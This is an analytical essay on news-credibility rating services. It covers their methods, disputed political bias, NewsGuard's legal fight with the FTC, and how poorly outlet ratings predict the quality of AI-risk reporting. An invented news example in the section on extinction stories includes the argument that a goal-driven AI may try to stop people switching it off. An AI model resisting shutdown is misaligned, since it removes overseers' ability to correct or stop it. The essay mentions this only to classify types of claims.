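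The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 with journalists' scores. This agreement is only partly circular, because the links are new information that didn't have to match anyone's ratings. But the method needs sites that people have already labelled, and any mistakes in those labels will spread along the links. It may also favour prestigious outlets, since large newspapers often cite one another. A method that lowers a site's score for linking to unreliable sites could penalise a fact-checker that links to false stories to debunk them.

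Bhadani, Flammini and colleagues (2020) proposed using the diversity of a site's audience as a signal of reliability that doesn't depend on anyone's ratings. They used web browsing records to compare this signal with experts' reliability ratings. A close match would be better evidence that the ratings are accurate than a match from a model trained on ratings, because visitors were choosing what to read, not copying a rater. However, a celebrity gossip site can attract readers of every political persuasion without checking its facts, and a careful specialist magazine may appeal mostly to one side.

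## Whether the ratings are politically biased, and the dispute over NewsGuard

On average, right-leaning news outlets get lower credibility scores than left-leaning ones. Critics say the raters are biased, while defenders say that more right-leaning outlets publish false stories or hide who runs them. The defenders have good evidence about the least credible sites, which Republicans and Democrats both tend to distrust. There is much less evidence on whether raters treat larger conservative outlets fairly. The main study of NewsGuard did not test whether its analysts penalise the same faults equally on both sides.

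### The case against the raters

The conservative Media Research Center compared how Ad Fontes Media rates outlets on each side. The Daily Wire's *Media Ratings Firm Trying To Influence What News Sites You Visit* reported the results, apparently in 2023:

| Ad Fontes's verdict | Outlets it places on the left | Outlets it places on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 64% | 32% |
| Unreliable | 2.9% | 29% |

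Right-leaning outlets were half as likely as left-leaning ones to be rated reliable and ten times as likely to be rated unreliable. Otero, Ad Fontes's founder, confirmed to The Daily Wire that most of the company's investors and advisers were on the left. The company had also sent an email that praised the "wheels of justice" after a Georgia prosecutor indicted Donald Trump. Otero replied that the analysts who score articles are evenly divided among left, center and right. The Daily Wire had an interest in the dispute because Ad Fontes had given it 32.79 out of 64.

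The article also accused Ad Fontes of specific mistakes, such as dismissing the theory that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan as "baseless". Examples like this can be better evidence of bias than averages because anyone can examine the judgement and decide whether it was wrong. But critics choose the examples, which therefore don't show how often raters make such mistakes or whether raters also make mistakes that favour the other side.

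The conservative Washington Free Beacon made a similar case against NewsGuard in June 2026. In *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, Sibarium (2026) reported that NewsGuard rates *China Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, as more than twice as reliable as the conservative American broadcaster Newsmax. Newsmax must have scored below 50 out of 100. Sibarium also recalled that Steven Brill, a NewsGuard co-founder, suggested in 2020 that the *New York Post*'s story about Hunter Biden's laptop was a "hoax", although the laptop was real.

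If most raters share one side's politics, they may excuse errors they would have made themselves. NewsGuard's published criteria don't rule this out, because an analyst still has to decide whether an outlet's false claims are serious enough for it to lose 22 points.

The comparison with *China Daily* is weaker evidence of left-wing bias. None of NewsGuard's nine criteria is about independence from government, and a state newspaper can earn points by naming its owner and writers. It would be reasonable to object that such a score doesn't measure trustworthiness, but that flaw would exist whatever the analysts' politics.

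In its lawsuit against the American government, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), NewsGuard points out that some conservative outlets outscore liberal ones: Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, the *Washington Examiner* higher than the Daily Beast, and the Daily Caller higher than Daily Kos. These examples disprove any claim that conservative outlets always score lower, but with thousands of outlets to choose from, either side can find pairs that support its case.

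NewsGuard adds that within a few months one advocacy group accused it of bias against conservatives and another of bias in their favor. Getting complaints from both sides doesn't prove that NewsGuard is fair, because a rater who took 15 points off every conservative site would still get complaints from left-wing sites with low scores.

### What a gap in averages can show

Suppose careful outlets deserve 90 points and careless ones 40. In one imaginary country, the raters are fair, but 80% of left-leaning outlets are careful and only 50% of right-leaning ones are. In another, 80% of outlets on each side are careful, but the raters take 15 points off every right-leaning outlet.

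| | Left average | Right average | Careful left outlet | Careful right outlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair raters, different practices | 80 | 65 | 90 | 90 |
| Biased raters, same practices | 80 | 65 | 90 | 75 |

The averages are identical, so they can't show which country's raters are biased. Comparing the ratings of equally careful outlets would, but this requires a measure of care that doesn't come from the raters. Records of false claims might work, although the fact-checkers who compile them could have the same political leanings as the raters.

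A more convincing test would be an experiment in which researchers wrote pairs of articles with the same errors and quality of sourcing, one flattering Republicans and the other Democrats, and had professional analysts score them without seeing an outlet's name. If one side's articles consistently scored lower, their quality could not explain it. Ad Fontes could also separately publish the scores its conservative analysts gave before any discussion. If they rated right-leaning outlets as harshly as their liberal colleagues did, the charge of bias would be much harder to defend.

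The gap also depends on which outlets a service places on each side. Ad Fontes put CNN, ABC, CBS, NBC and the *New York Times*, which all have large reporting staffs, on the left. If there were 100 outlets on the left and 30 of the 64 reliable ones moved to the center, 34 of the remaining 70, or 49%, would be reliable. At most 3 of the 70, or about 4%, would be unreliable, still far below the 29% on the right. Different labels could therefore explain part of the gap in reliable outlets but very little of the gap in unreliable ones.

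Ad Fontes scores opinion below news reporting, which puts talk programmes such as *The Ben Shapiro Show* (24.61) at a disadvantage. If the right had more of these programmes, that alone would produce a gap between left and right scores. The *Wall Street Journal*, which has a large newsroom, was the highest-scoring outlet on the right at 43.63, above the *Washington Post* at 38.37.

### The Complexity Science Hub study

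The most thorough outside examination of NewsGuard's database is *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard* (Lühring, Metzler and colleagues, 2025). Several of the researchers work at the Complexity Science Hub, a research center in Vienna. The paper covers ratings of more than 11,000 sources in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Austria and Italy, from NewsGuard's first ratings in 2019 to September 2024.

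A rating service can be biased in which sites it chooses to rate, for example by seeking out conspiracy sites on the right and ignoring those on the left. NewsGuard selects most sites by traffic. Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard* (2025) reports a manual check of sources in the United States, Britain and Germany, which found that the database missed almost no news sites with substantial traffic and that the missing sites did not lean systematically towards either side. This is good evidence against biased selection, at least among popular sites.

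Right-leaning sources scored lower on average. In Germany and Austria, left-leaning sources scored nearly twice as high as right-leaning ones, and the pattern was similar in the United States. Jula Lühring, the study's first author, attributes the gap to small, highly partisan sites that lack the editorial practices and transparency NewsGuard looks for. She concludes that an inherent bias against conservative sources "seems unlikely".

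The researchers have weaker evidence on scoring than on selection. Their evidence that right-leaning sites lack good editorial practices comes mainly from the marks NewsGuard's analysts gave those sites. The database would look the same if the analysts were judging right-leaning sites more harshly, as in the two imaginary countries. In slides about the study, *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness*, the researchers write of NewsGuard's ratings that "it's not reproducible, and we can't validate it". They also report that only about a third of sources, mostly American, have a political label.

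Jana Lasser, another of the researchers, points out that NewsGuard's scores match those of other services, as Lin and colleagues found in a paper that Lasser co-wrote. This agreement makes it less likely that NewsGuard is unusually biased, but it can't rule out a bias that all the services share. The Complexity Science Hub's headline, which says the study "Finds No Bias", is therefore too strong. The study found no sign of bias in selection, but it did not independently test for bias in scoring.

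Scores differed greatly between countries:

| Country | Average NewsGuard score |
|---|---|
| Germany | 77 |
| Austria | 77 |
| Italy | 71 |
| France | 65 |
| United States | 57 |

About 76% of the sources in NewsGuard's database are American, and their average score is below NewsGuard's cut-off of 60. That average counts an obscure site as much as a national newspaper, so it doesn't measure the reliability of the news a typical American reads. When average scores fell over time, it was because NewsGuard had added low-scoring sites. The scores of individual sites rarely changed, and coverage has been fairly stable since about 2022 in the United States, France, Italy, Germany and Canada. This stability makes the database more useful for research, but it doesn't rule out bias, because consistently biased ratings would also be stable.

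Lühring and colleagues warn mainly against sorting sources into "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy" at 60 points. They note that a few heavily shared sites, such as Breitbart and the German tabloid *Bild*, score close to that line. Suppose a group shares 1,000 links, of which 700 go to sites scoring 90, 200 to a site scoring 61, and 100 to sites scoring 30. If the site scoring 61 drops to 59, the average score of the links falls only from 78.2 to 77.8, but the share of "untrustworthy" links triples from 10% to 30%.

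The researchers found that, with binary labels, the choice of database version could distort political trends, such as a jump after 2020 in Republicans' links to untrustworthy sites. They recommend using the full scores where possible.

### When Republicans and Democrats do the rating

If the politics of professional raters caused the gap, it should disappear when Republicans' and Democrats' ratings count equally. Pennycook and Rand tested something close to this in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality* (2019). In two experiments, with 1,010 and 970 participants, Americans rated how much they trusted 60 news sources, a mix of mainstream outlets, hyperpartisan sites and sites that publish blatantly false stories.

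When Pennycook and Rand gave Republicans' and Democrats' ratings equal weight, with one exception every mainstream outlet scored higher than every hyperpartisan or fake news site. The balanced ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. Republicans trusted mainstream outlets more than hyperpartisan or fake news sites, but by a smaller margin than Democrats did, mostly because they trusted mainstream outlets less.

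This is strong evidence that people don't have to be liberal to recognise the worst sites. It is weaker evidence on whether Fox News deserves a lower score than the *New York Times*, because the wide gap between mainstream outlets and fake news sites accounts for much of the correlation. Participants also tended to distrust sites they had never heard of. When Pennycook and Rand excluded ratings from people unfamiliar with a site, the crowd became much worse at telling good sources from bad. A careful but little-known magazine would probably do badly if crowds rated it.

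Mosleh, Pennycook, Rand and colleagues extended the approach in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (2024), a study of 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 election. Conservative users shared far more links to low-quality news sites than liberal users did. This remained true when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites, and even when only Republicans did.

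The result makes it hard to attribute the whole political gap to liberal raters. But it concerns the links people shared, not the average quality of outlets on each side. It is also not an independent replication, because two of the researchers had also run the earlier experiments.

### Who uses the ratings

A low rating can reduce an outlet's advertising revenue as well as harm its reputation. Companies usually buy online advertising through automated software, and the average campaign runs on 44,000 websites, according to NewsGuard. Advertisers cannot check them all, so advertising agencies use ratings to avoid sites that might embarrass their clients. NewsGuard reports, for example, that in 2019 the insurer GEICO was unintentionally the largest advertiser on Sputnik News, a site the Kremlin controls.

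An outlet can therefore lose money because of a low score that none of its readers has seen. NewsGuard says this explains the hostility of Newsmax, which has a lower score than Fox News, *National Review* and the *Washington Times* and competes with them for advertisers. But the risk of losing money also gives Newsmax a legitimate interest in whether its score is fair.

Technology companies are involved too. NewsGuard's subscribers can see its scores beside links in search results and social media feeds. The Daily Wire reported that Ad Fontes was a partner of Facebook's owner, Meta. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, pressed Microsoft to renounce its support for NewsGuard and its educational programme.

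In February 2023, NewsGuard began offering its data to AI companies to train chatbots to avoid misinformation. This worries critics because people who ask a chatbot a question can't tell whether a NewsGuard score affected the answer, whereas anyone who sees a score of 45 beside a link can read NewsGuard's explanation and disagree. However, licensing the data doesn't show how much any chatbot relies on it.

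NewsGuard itself may have little influence on advertising. The company says it has less than 0.1% of the market for tools that help advertisers avoid unsuitable sites. If that is right, NewsGuard could hardly deprive conservative media of advertising by itself, though a large agency could still hurt a particular outlet by using NewsGuard's ratings for all its clients.

### Newsmax and the advertising merger

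Newsmax has accused NewsGuard of bias since 2022 and lobbied Republicans in Congress to investigate it. Andrew Ferguson, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, joined the criticism in November 2024. He wrote on X that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. President Trump made Ferguson the FTC's chairman in January 2025.

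On 20 May 2025, the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. It contained 31 requests for records going back to the company's founding in 2018, including records on its ratings, methods, finances and customers. NewsGuard handed over more than 40,000 pages but objected to much of the demand.

The advertising company Omnicom sought the FTC's approval to buy its rival Interpublic and become the world's largest advertising agency. In June 2025, the FTC proposed to allow the deal if Omnicom agreed not to direct advertising according to publishers' "political or ideological viewpoints". Newsmax complained in a letter that Omnicom could still use NewsGuard.

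In September, the FTC expanded its definition of political viewpoints to include those about "the veracity of news reporting" and "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics". Under this definition, an agency that avoids an outlet because a rating service says it publishes false stories would be acting on a political viewpoint. The FTC's concern has some basis, since people can label a politically inconvenient claim "misinformation" and later turn out to be wrong. But the definition seems broad enough to also cover avoiding an outlet because it fabricates quotations.

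NewsGuard says the only public comments supporting this change came from Newsmax and groups it funds. The FTC also cites a comment from the British broadcaster GB News.

### What each side argues in court

NewsGuard sued the FTC and Ferguson in federal court in Washington on 6 February 2026. It argues that they retaliated against it for speech protected by the First Amendment, and that the demand for records was so broad that it also violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. To prove retaliation, NewsGuard must show that its speech was protected, that the government's action would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech caused the action.

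Ferguson's *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* gives the fullest statement of the government's case. In March 2026, it rejected NewsGuard's request to cancel the demand.

| Issue | NewsGuard | FTC |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the demand | To punish it for giving conservative outlets low ratings | To find out whether advertisers and agencies agreed to boycott publishers, which could break antitrust law |
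| Whether the FTC singled it out | Ferguson attacked it by name before becoming chairman | It was one of 17 recipients whose demands were still outstanding |
| Harm | Legal bills approached 30% of its revenue from advertising services | Investigations always cost money, and NewsGuard has not changed what it publishes |
| The merger condition | A government blacklist | A remedy for reduced competition that doesn't name NewsGuard |
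| The records | Journalism and confidential customer lists | Mostly a commercial product that it licenses privately |

The FTC's theory depends on an agreement between competitors. A company can refuse to advertise on Newsmax for almost any reason, but competing companies may break the law if they agree to refuse together. NewsGuard's tiny market share doesn't fully rebut the theory, since competitors could in principle use even a little-known list to coordinate a boycott. But selling the same ratings to several customers doesn't prove that those customers agreed on anything.

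Ferguson also argues that the merger condition can't have caused the demand for records, because the demand came first. That is true, but a later action can still be evidence of an earlier motive. NewsGuard quotes Ferguson as saying in April 2025 that regulators "can cost you a lot of money" and that the easiest response is "Do what we say". Foretek (2026) reported in *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation* that the FTC told the court NewsGuard had mischaracterised his remarks.

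The FTC sent a similar demand to the progressive group Media Matters on the same day as the one to NewsGuard. Another judge, Sparkle Sooknanan, had already blocked that demand in August 2025, calling the case "a straightforward First Amendment violation". An appeals panel refused to suspend her order while the FTC appealed. Media Matters dropped its lawsuit in May 2026 after the FTC agreed never to send it a substantially similar demand, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025).

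NewsGuard may win its case without proving that its ratings are fair. It says they are non-partisan, but also that the First Amendment would protect them even if they weren't. This principle already helped NewsGuard in March 2025, when a judge dismissed a lawsuit by the left-leaning site Consortium News over its low rating. NewsGuard quotes the judge as calling the disputed statements "non-actionable expressions of opinion". Such a ruling protects NewsGuard's right to publish a rating without establishing that the rating is accurate.

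### The lower court and the appeal

The FTC withdrew its demand for NewsGuard's records in mid-April 2026. It said it no longer needed them because three more advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, had agreed to a settlement. The settlement bars them from directing clients' spending based on opinions about an outlet's accuracy or journalistic standards unless the client explicitly asks. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that the FTC called these conditions "materially identical" to Omnicom's.

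If the conditions really are the same, a company that wants to use NewsGuard can still tell its agency to, which makes "blacklist" something of an exaggeration. But agencies usually manage these campaigns, and NewsGuard loses the chance to sell them its ratings for use across all their clients. One long-standing customer that did a lot of business with Omnicom and Interpublic had already declined to renew its contract, citing a need for a "more cautious approach".

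*A First Amendment Win*, an article from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the withdrawal but argued that the restrictions on the advertising agencies still put indirect pressure on NewsGuard. The Washington Times (2026) described the settlement in terms closer to the FTC's, as a promise by the agencies not to collude in using ratings to decide where to buy ads.

NewsGuard asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the FTC from enforcing the demand and the merger condition while the case continued, but Judge Dabney Friedrich refused. According to a NewsGuard lawyer, the judge said the company had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later victory could not undo. The reported reason doesn't settle whether the FTC retaliated, and NewsGuard can ask for an injunction again.

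NewsGuard appealed immediately, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the case on 6 October 2026. NewsGuard's lawyer, Robert Corn-Revere, told the judges that the First Amendment "restrains governmental actors and protects private ones", according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses To Block FTC Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). The judges asked him what kind of harm the investigation and the merger settlement had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. Now that the FTC has withdrawn its demand, NewsGuard's claim of continuing harm rests largely on the business it is losing because of the merger condition. No ruling had been reported by 5 December 2026.

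## Whether an outlet rating says anything about its AI risk reporting

No one appears to have tested whether outlets with high credibility scores report on AI risk more accurately than outlets with low ones. No study seems to have checked outlet ratings against independent judgements of science articles in general, either. Indirect evidence suggests that ratings help readers avoid sites that make things up, but are much less useful for choosing between two respectable outlets' articles on human extinction.

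### The nearest test

The closest study is about climate change. In *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment*, Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had three climate scientists and three journalists rate the credibility of 50 popular articles on a scale from 1 to 5. Raters within each group agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 among the scientists and 0.83 among the journalists. The two groups' average scores had a rank correlation of 0.77.

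This suggests that people without scientific training can often tell a good climate article from a bad one, which is good news for services such as NewsGuard, whose analysts are journalists. But both groups gave low scores to articles from right-leaning outlets, which may explain much of the agreement. Among the 24 articles from centrist outlets, the two groups' scores were not significantly correlated, though a moderate correlation could easily go undetected in so small a sample.

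The journalists most often justified their scores by the publication's reputation, while the scientists relied more on evidence and accuracy. All three journalists gave a BBC article 5 out of 5, but all three scientists gave it 3, complaining of misleading images and of the word "hothouse" in the headline, which suggested a runaway warming that can't happen on Earth. The scientists rated a Daily Wire article about an academic study 1.67 points higher on average than the journalists did. One journalist wrote that its credibility was "undermined by association" with earlier content on the site. A reader who judges an article by its outlet's rating is likewise judging it by where it was published rather than by its evidence and accuracy.

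### How much articles from one outlet differ

A single outlet's articles can receive very different scores, as Ad Fontes Media's ratings of the Associated Press show. Mohammadinodooshan and Carlsson (2023), in *Understanding Differences in News Article Interaction Patterns on Facebook*, used the company's scores for 31,408 articles from 1,121 publishers, an average of 28 per publisher. They chose article scores over publisher scores because a publisher's articles are not all equally reliable. A researcher could use data like these to calculate how much of the variation in reliability is within outlets rather than between them.

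In *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, economists Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on experts' ratings and used it to score the political slant of about a million articles on politics and public affairs from some 100 American outlets. About 70% of the variation in slant was within outlets rather than between them. Opinion pieces and national news were much more slanted than other articles.

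An article's slant depends on its writer as well as its outlet. In *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*, Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx (2026) analysed more than nine million American newspaper articles and followed journalists who changed employers. When journalists moved, their slant shifted by about 77% of the gap between the old newspaper's average and the new one's. In the main breakdown, newspapers accounted for 19% of the variation in slant and journalists for 16%, though the journalists' share was 10% in another of their models. If reporting quality also varies by journalist, an outlet's AI coverage could change noticeably when it hires a new technology reporter, long before its rating changes.

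However, quality may vary less than slant within an outlet. For example, an outlet might publish columnists from both parties and hold them all to the same standard of accuracy. Errors in the software's scores may also exaggerate the variation within outlets, because they affect single articles but largely cancel out in an outlet's average. When Braghieri and colleagues' model was tested on articles outside its training data, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the experts' labels.

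Human judges have also found mainstream outlets hard to tell apart. For Budak, Goel and Rao's *Fair and Balanced?*, 749 people recruited online classified 10,502 political articles from 15 major American outlets. According to the University of Michigan School of Information, the outlets were much more alike than people usually assume, except in their coverage of political scandals. The more similar the outlets are, the less a reader learns about an article from knowing which one published it.

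An outlet may also be more reliable on some subjects than on others. *Empirical Evaluation of Three Common Assumptions in Building Political Media Bias Datasets* (Ganguly, Kulshrestha and colleagues, 2020) warns against assuming that an outlet has the same political leaning on every topic. Wikipedia's editors distinguish between topics when they assess sources. They consider the *Huffington Post* fairly reliable on non-political topics, but a program trained on editors' treatment of sources gave it only a 7% probability of being reliable on Covid-19, according to *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (2024).

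Researchers who apply outlet labels to articles lose these differences, sometimes knowingly. *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024* (2025) calls article-level labels preferable but relies on website scores because rating tens of thousands of articles by hand is difficult. *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia* (2022) matches Wikipedia's news citations to Media Bias/Fact Check's outlet ratings. It notes that the *New York Times* is mostly reliable "except for some Op-Eds", but its method gives citations to those op-eds the newspaper's "High" label too.

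### How well an outlet's score can predict an article's quality

Suppose a service knows the true average quality of every outlet on a 100-point scale, and these averages have a standard deviation of 10 points. Suppose also that the articles within each outlet vary around its average with a standard deviation of 10. The correlation between the outlet's score and an article's quality is then:

r = SD of outlets / √(SD of outlets² + SD of articles²) = 10 / √(10² + 10²) = 0.71

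If articles within an outlet vary twice as much, with a standard deviation of 20, the correlation falls to 10 / √(10² + 20²) = 0.45. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that 30% of the variation in slant is between outlets. This implies a correlation of √0.30, or 0.55, which lies between the values in the two examples.

Suppose a reader picks one random article from each of two outlets whose averages are 10 points apart. If quality follows a bell curve, these figures imply that the article from the outlet with the higher average will be the better one 76% of the time in the first case and 64% in the second, compared with 50% by chance.

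Both correlations are optimistic for AI risk reporting, because they are based on the assumption that an outlet covers every subject equally well. A newspaper might have a specialist who has followed AI for a decade, or it might give the story to whoever is free. If differences between outlets' AI coverage and their overall quality added variation with a standard deviation of 10, the correlations would fall to 0.58 and 0.41. They would be lower still for someone who reads only respectable outlets, since the averages of those outlets are closer together.

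Raters may not read any of an outlet's AI coverage. If 1% of an outlet's articles were about AI, a random sample of five, the minimum at Media Bias/Fact Check, would include none of them 95% of the time. A sample of 15, the minimum at Ad Fontes, would include none 86% of the time. Most of the AI articles wouldn't be about extinction.

### The parts of an extinction story

Reports of extinction warnings usually combine several kinds of claim, as in this invented example:

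> Petra Holm, a safety researcher, resigned from a leading AI company on Monday. "They are building something they can't control," Holm said. An AI system with a goal may try to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Holm puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2040 at 20%.

| Claim | What a checker can establish now | Rating criteria that apply |
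|---|---|---|
| Event: Holm resigned on Monday | Whether it happened, and when | False content, failed fact checks, corrections |
| Attributed opinion: the company can't control what it is building | Whether Holm said it, and in what context | Responsible presentation, sourcing, headlines |
| Technical explanation: why AI might resist a shutdown | Whether it matches the research and includes the main assumptions | Sourcing and accuracy, if the rater knows the field |
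| Forecast: a 20% chance of extinction by 2040 | Whether the reporter gave the right number, date and conditions | Headlines and sourcing, but nothing that tests the forecast itself |

Ratings are most informative about how accurately an outlet reports the basic facts of an event. An outlet that checks names and dates in its political news probably checks them in its AI news too, and a good corrections policy helps when it makes a mistake. For example, an editor could have fixed *Fortune*'s headline about Jacob Coxon's time at Anthropic in a minute.

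A reporter can quote an opinion accurately and still mislead readers. Holm may have been talking about a future system, while readers think of today's chatbots. NewsGuard's criterion on news and opinion covers how an outlet handles its own opinions, so it doesn't settle whether Holm is right.

Only someone who knows the subject can properly check the technical explanation. In the climate study, one scientist recognised the research behind an article as "repeatedly debunked". A journalist without that background would have been unlikely to recognise this. For Holm's story, a checker would have to know whether experiments on current models support the explanation and whether the results are likely to hold for superintelligence, which specialists disagree about.

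Nobody can check the forecast until 2040, and even then one outcome would be weak evidence of who judged the risk better. If people are still alive, a sceptic who put the risk of extinction at 1% will score better than Holm, who put it at 20%, but both thought survival more likely. If people are extinct, nobody will be left to check. Holm's record on nearer events, such as when AI will reach a certain ability, would be a better test of judgement, though success there might not carry over to forecasting extinction.

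Ad Fontes partly addresses this problem. As Otero explained in 2021, its analysts assess the "likelihood of veracity" instead of sorting claims into true and false, a method meant to cover claims that nobody can fact-check. This makes sense for uncertain claims, but the score then depends on what the analysts already think about AI. AI was not among the 18 issues that Ad Fontes used to balance its panels in 2021, so three analysts who all think human extinction from AI is absurd could count as a balanced panel.

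Raters have misjudged unsettled questions before. The Daily Economy's *Who Fact Checks the Fact Checkers?*, a critical report on the industry, says that NewsGuard marked websites down for mentioning the theory that Covid-19 leaked from a lab. NewsGuard later acknowledged that the theory was unsubstantiated but "not provably false" and issued at least 21 corrections. A service that treated either warnings of extinction from AI or doubts about those warnings as misinformation could make the same mistake.

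### Omissions, sources and proportion

An outlet can mislead people about AI risk without printing anything false. In *The Media Bias Detector* (2025), Haider, Tohidi and colleagues cite ten front-page articles about Hillary Clinton's emails that the *New York Times* ran in eight days before the 2016 election. Every article could have been accurate, in which case the coverage would not have affected an outlet rating.

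Rating services do look for some omissions. Ad Fontes often takes articles from many outlets on the same day, which Otero says lets analysts consider what an outlet left out and which topics it chose. But the services' checks are mainly designed to find omissions that favour the left or the right. Neither party benefited when AP left out Evan Hubinger's 10% estimate, or when the four full reports on Coxon's warning named no sceptics, so a politically balanced panel has no special reason to notice either omission.

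Balance is also harder to judge for AI risk than for climate change. *SciLens* (Smeros, Castillo and Aberer, 2019) notes that a recognised fault in science journalism is giving a fringe theory as much space as the scientific consensus. A climate scientist can spot this fault because climate science has a consensus. AI experts disagree widely about extinction, so an article that gives each side equal space might be fair or might exaggerate the support for one of them.

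No rating reflects whether an outlet gives existential risk the right amount of attention compared with other dangers. None of NewsGuard's nine criteria requires an outlet to cover any particular subject, so a newspaper could score 100 whether it never mentioned existential risk or put it on the front page every day. Researchers can compare coverage of crime and disease with official statistics, and Haider and colleagues cite studies in which the attention journalists paid to such risks was unrelated or inversely related to the actual rates. No such rate exists for human extinction, so rating services have good reason not to grade outlets on proportion, since they would have to decide how likely extinction is.

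### Ratings as a first filter

Defenders of ratings can reply that this is too much to expect of a rating. NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* describes its standards as "apolitical criteria of journalistic practice", not as a test of expertise in any subject. Readers of an article on any subject, including AI, benefit if the outlet corrects its mistakes, labels opinion and names its writers. They also save time by ignoring a site that invents quotations, because its account of Holm's resignation would be worthless even if its explanation of superintelligence were excellent.

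There is some evidence that ratings reflect the accuracy of what outlets publish. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) had a language model compare 25,141 articles from 300 sites with Google search results and label each article as factual, mixed or misleading. The model did not see the sites' names. A simple program that used only each site's mix of labels correctly predicted Media Bias/Fact Check's factuality rating for 90% of the sites, or 95% when recent articles counted for more.

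That result is less impressive than it looks. A third of the sites had low credibility, which makes the sites easier to tell apart than mainstream newspapers would be. The Google results may also have included the same fact checks that Media Bias/Fact Check uses. The program had about 84 articles per site, enough for most of the variation between articles to cancel out, whereas a reader usually has one. Only 491 of the articles, or about 2%, were about technology and science.

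Filtering by outlet rating therefore works better for rejecting sources than for endorsing them. A very low score is a good reason to look for the same news elsewhere, though Lühring and colleagues caution against assuming that everything on an "untrustworthy" site is inaccurate. A high score makes it more likely that a reported event happened and that the quotations are real, but it gives a reader almost no reason to believe or dismiss a forecast about AI risk.

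### What a better measure would need

Existing tools for science news show how to judge one article at a time. At Science Feedback, scientists review individual articles and claims in their own field. They gave an article headlined "About Those Non-Disappearing Pacific Islands" a score of −1.2, or "Low", and published their comments with the score.

SciLens, the system that Smeros and colleagues built, does part of this work automatically for articles about health and nutrition. It measures, among other things, whether quotations come from named people and how closely an article matches the research it links to. Non-experts who saw these indicators judged quality more accurately than those who did not. The system's automatic score also agreed with experts better than unaided non-experts did. A story about a resignation may not be based on a research paper, so SciLens would need changes before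 it could assess coverage of extinction warnings. Its check for named sources would still be useful, since AP's report on Coxon cited sceptics without naming any.

For AI risk, coders could answer questions like these about each article:

- Did the events happen as described, and do the quotations match the originals?
- Did the reporter explain who made each forecast, for what period and on what assumptions?
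- Would specialists who disagree about the danger both accept the technical explanation as a fair account of the argument?
- Did the reporter mention what the sources stand to gain or lose, and quote an informed person who disagrees with them?
- Does the headline match the text?

The headline needs its own score because someone other than the article's author often writes it. Haider and colleagues found that headlines often leaned more Republican than their articles. A headline about extinction could similarly be more alarming or more dismissive than its article.

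The coders should include experts who think extinction from AI is fairly likely and others who think it is very unlikely. They should score the articles separately, without seeing the outlet's name, so that they can't rely on its reputation as the journalists in the climate study did. Researchers should publish each camp's scores. If both camps rate an explanation as fair, readers have good reason to trust it. If each camp gives high marks only to articles that support its own view, the scores mostly measure whether the coders agree with an article's conclusion.

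Researchers should also publish how much coders agreed on each question before discussing it. But they shouldn't keep only the questions with the highest agreement, because those may be poor guides to credibility. Bhuiyan and colleagues asked journalism students and freelancers to rate several features of the climate articles. The raters agreed most about how emotional a headline was (alpha of about 0.5), but those ratings had little relation to the experts' credibility scores. The ratings that matched the experts' scores best were of whether the headline represented the article, which was the question raters agreed on least (alpha below 0.2).

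Scoring whole outlets this way would take a lot of work. If the scores of an outlet's AI risk articles had a standard deviation of 20 points, coders would need to score about 100 articles to estimate the average with a standard error of 2 points (20 / √100). Many outlets haven't published that many, so it would make more sense to publish scores for their individual articles.

Software could reduce the cost and help measure prominence. The Media Bias Detector records the home pages of major news sites five times a day, ranks articles by their position, headline size and images, and uses language models such as GPT-4o to label their topic and tone. People check a random sample of the labels every day. The same method could track how often stories about existential risk reach the top of a home page and which stories they displace. Using GPT-4o to judge whether an article is fair would be more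 awkward, because OpenAI made the model and many of the articles would be about OpenAI.

With scores for enough articles, researchers could test whether outlet ratings predict the quality of AI risk reporting, both across all outlets and among only those that every rating service considers credible.

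## What experiments and surveys show about readers

People who read headlines about human extinction become somewhat more likely to believe AI could cause it, but there is no consistent evidence that they worry less about the harms AI already does. In the main field test of credibility labels, the labels hardly changed what the average person read or believed. Most Americans tell pollsters they are concerned about AI and human survival, though polls alone can't show how much of that concern comes from the news.

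### Extinction headlines and present harms

Critics of the September 2026 coverage complained that talk of extinction distracts the public from what AI is doing now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) had already tested part of that complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024 and randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were all about existential risk, another's were about immediate risks such as biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation, and the third's were about the benefits of AI. The fourth group read no headlines.

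The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*. This kept tone and political slant similar across the groups, so that differences in the answers would come from the subject matter.

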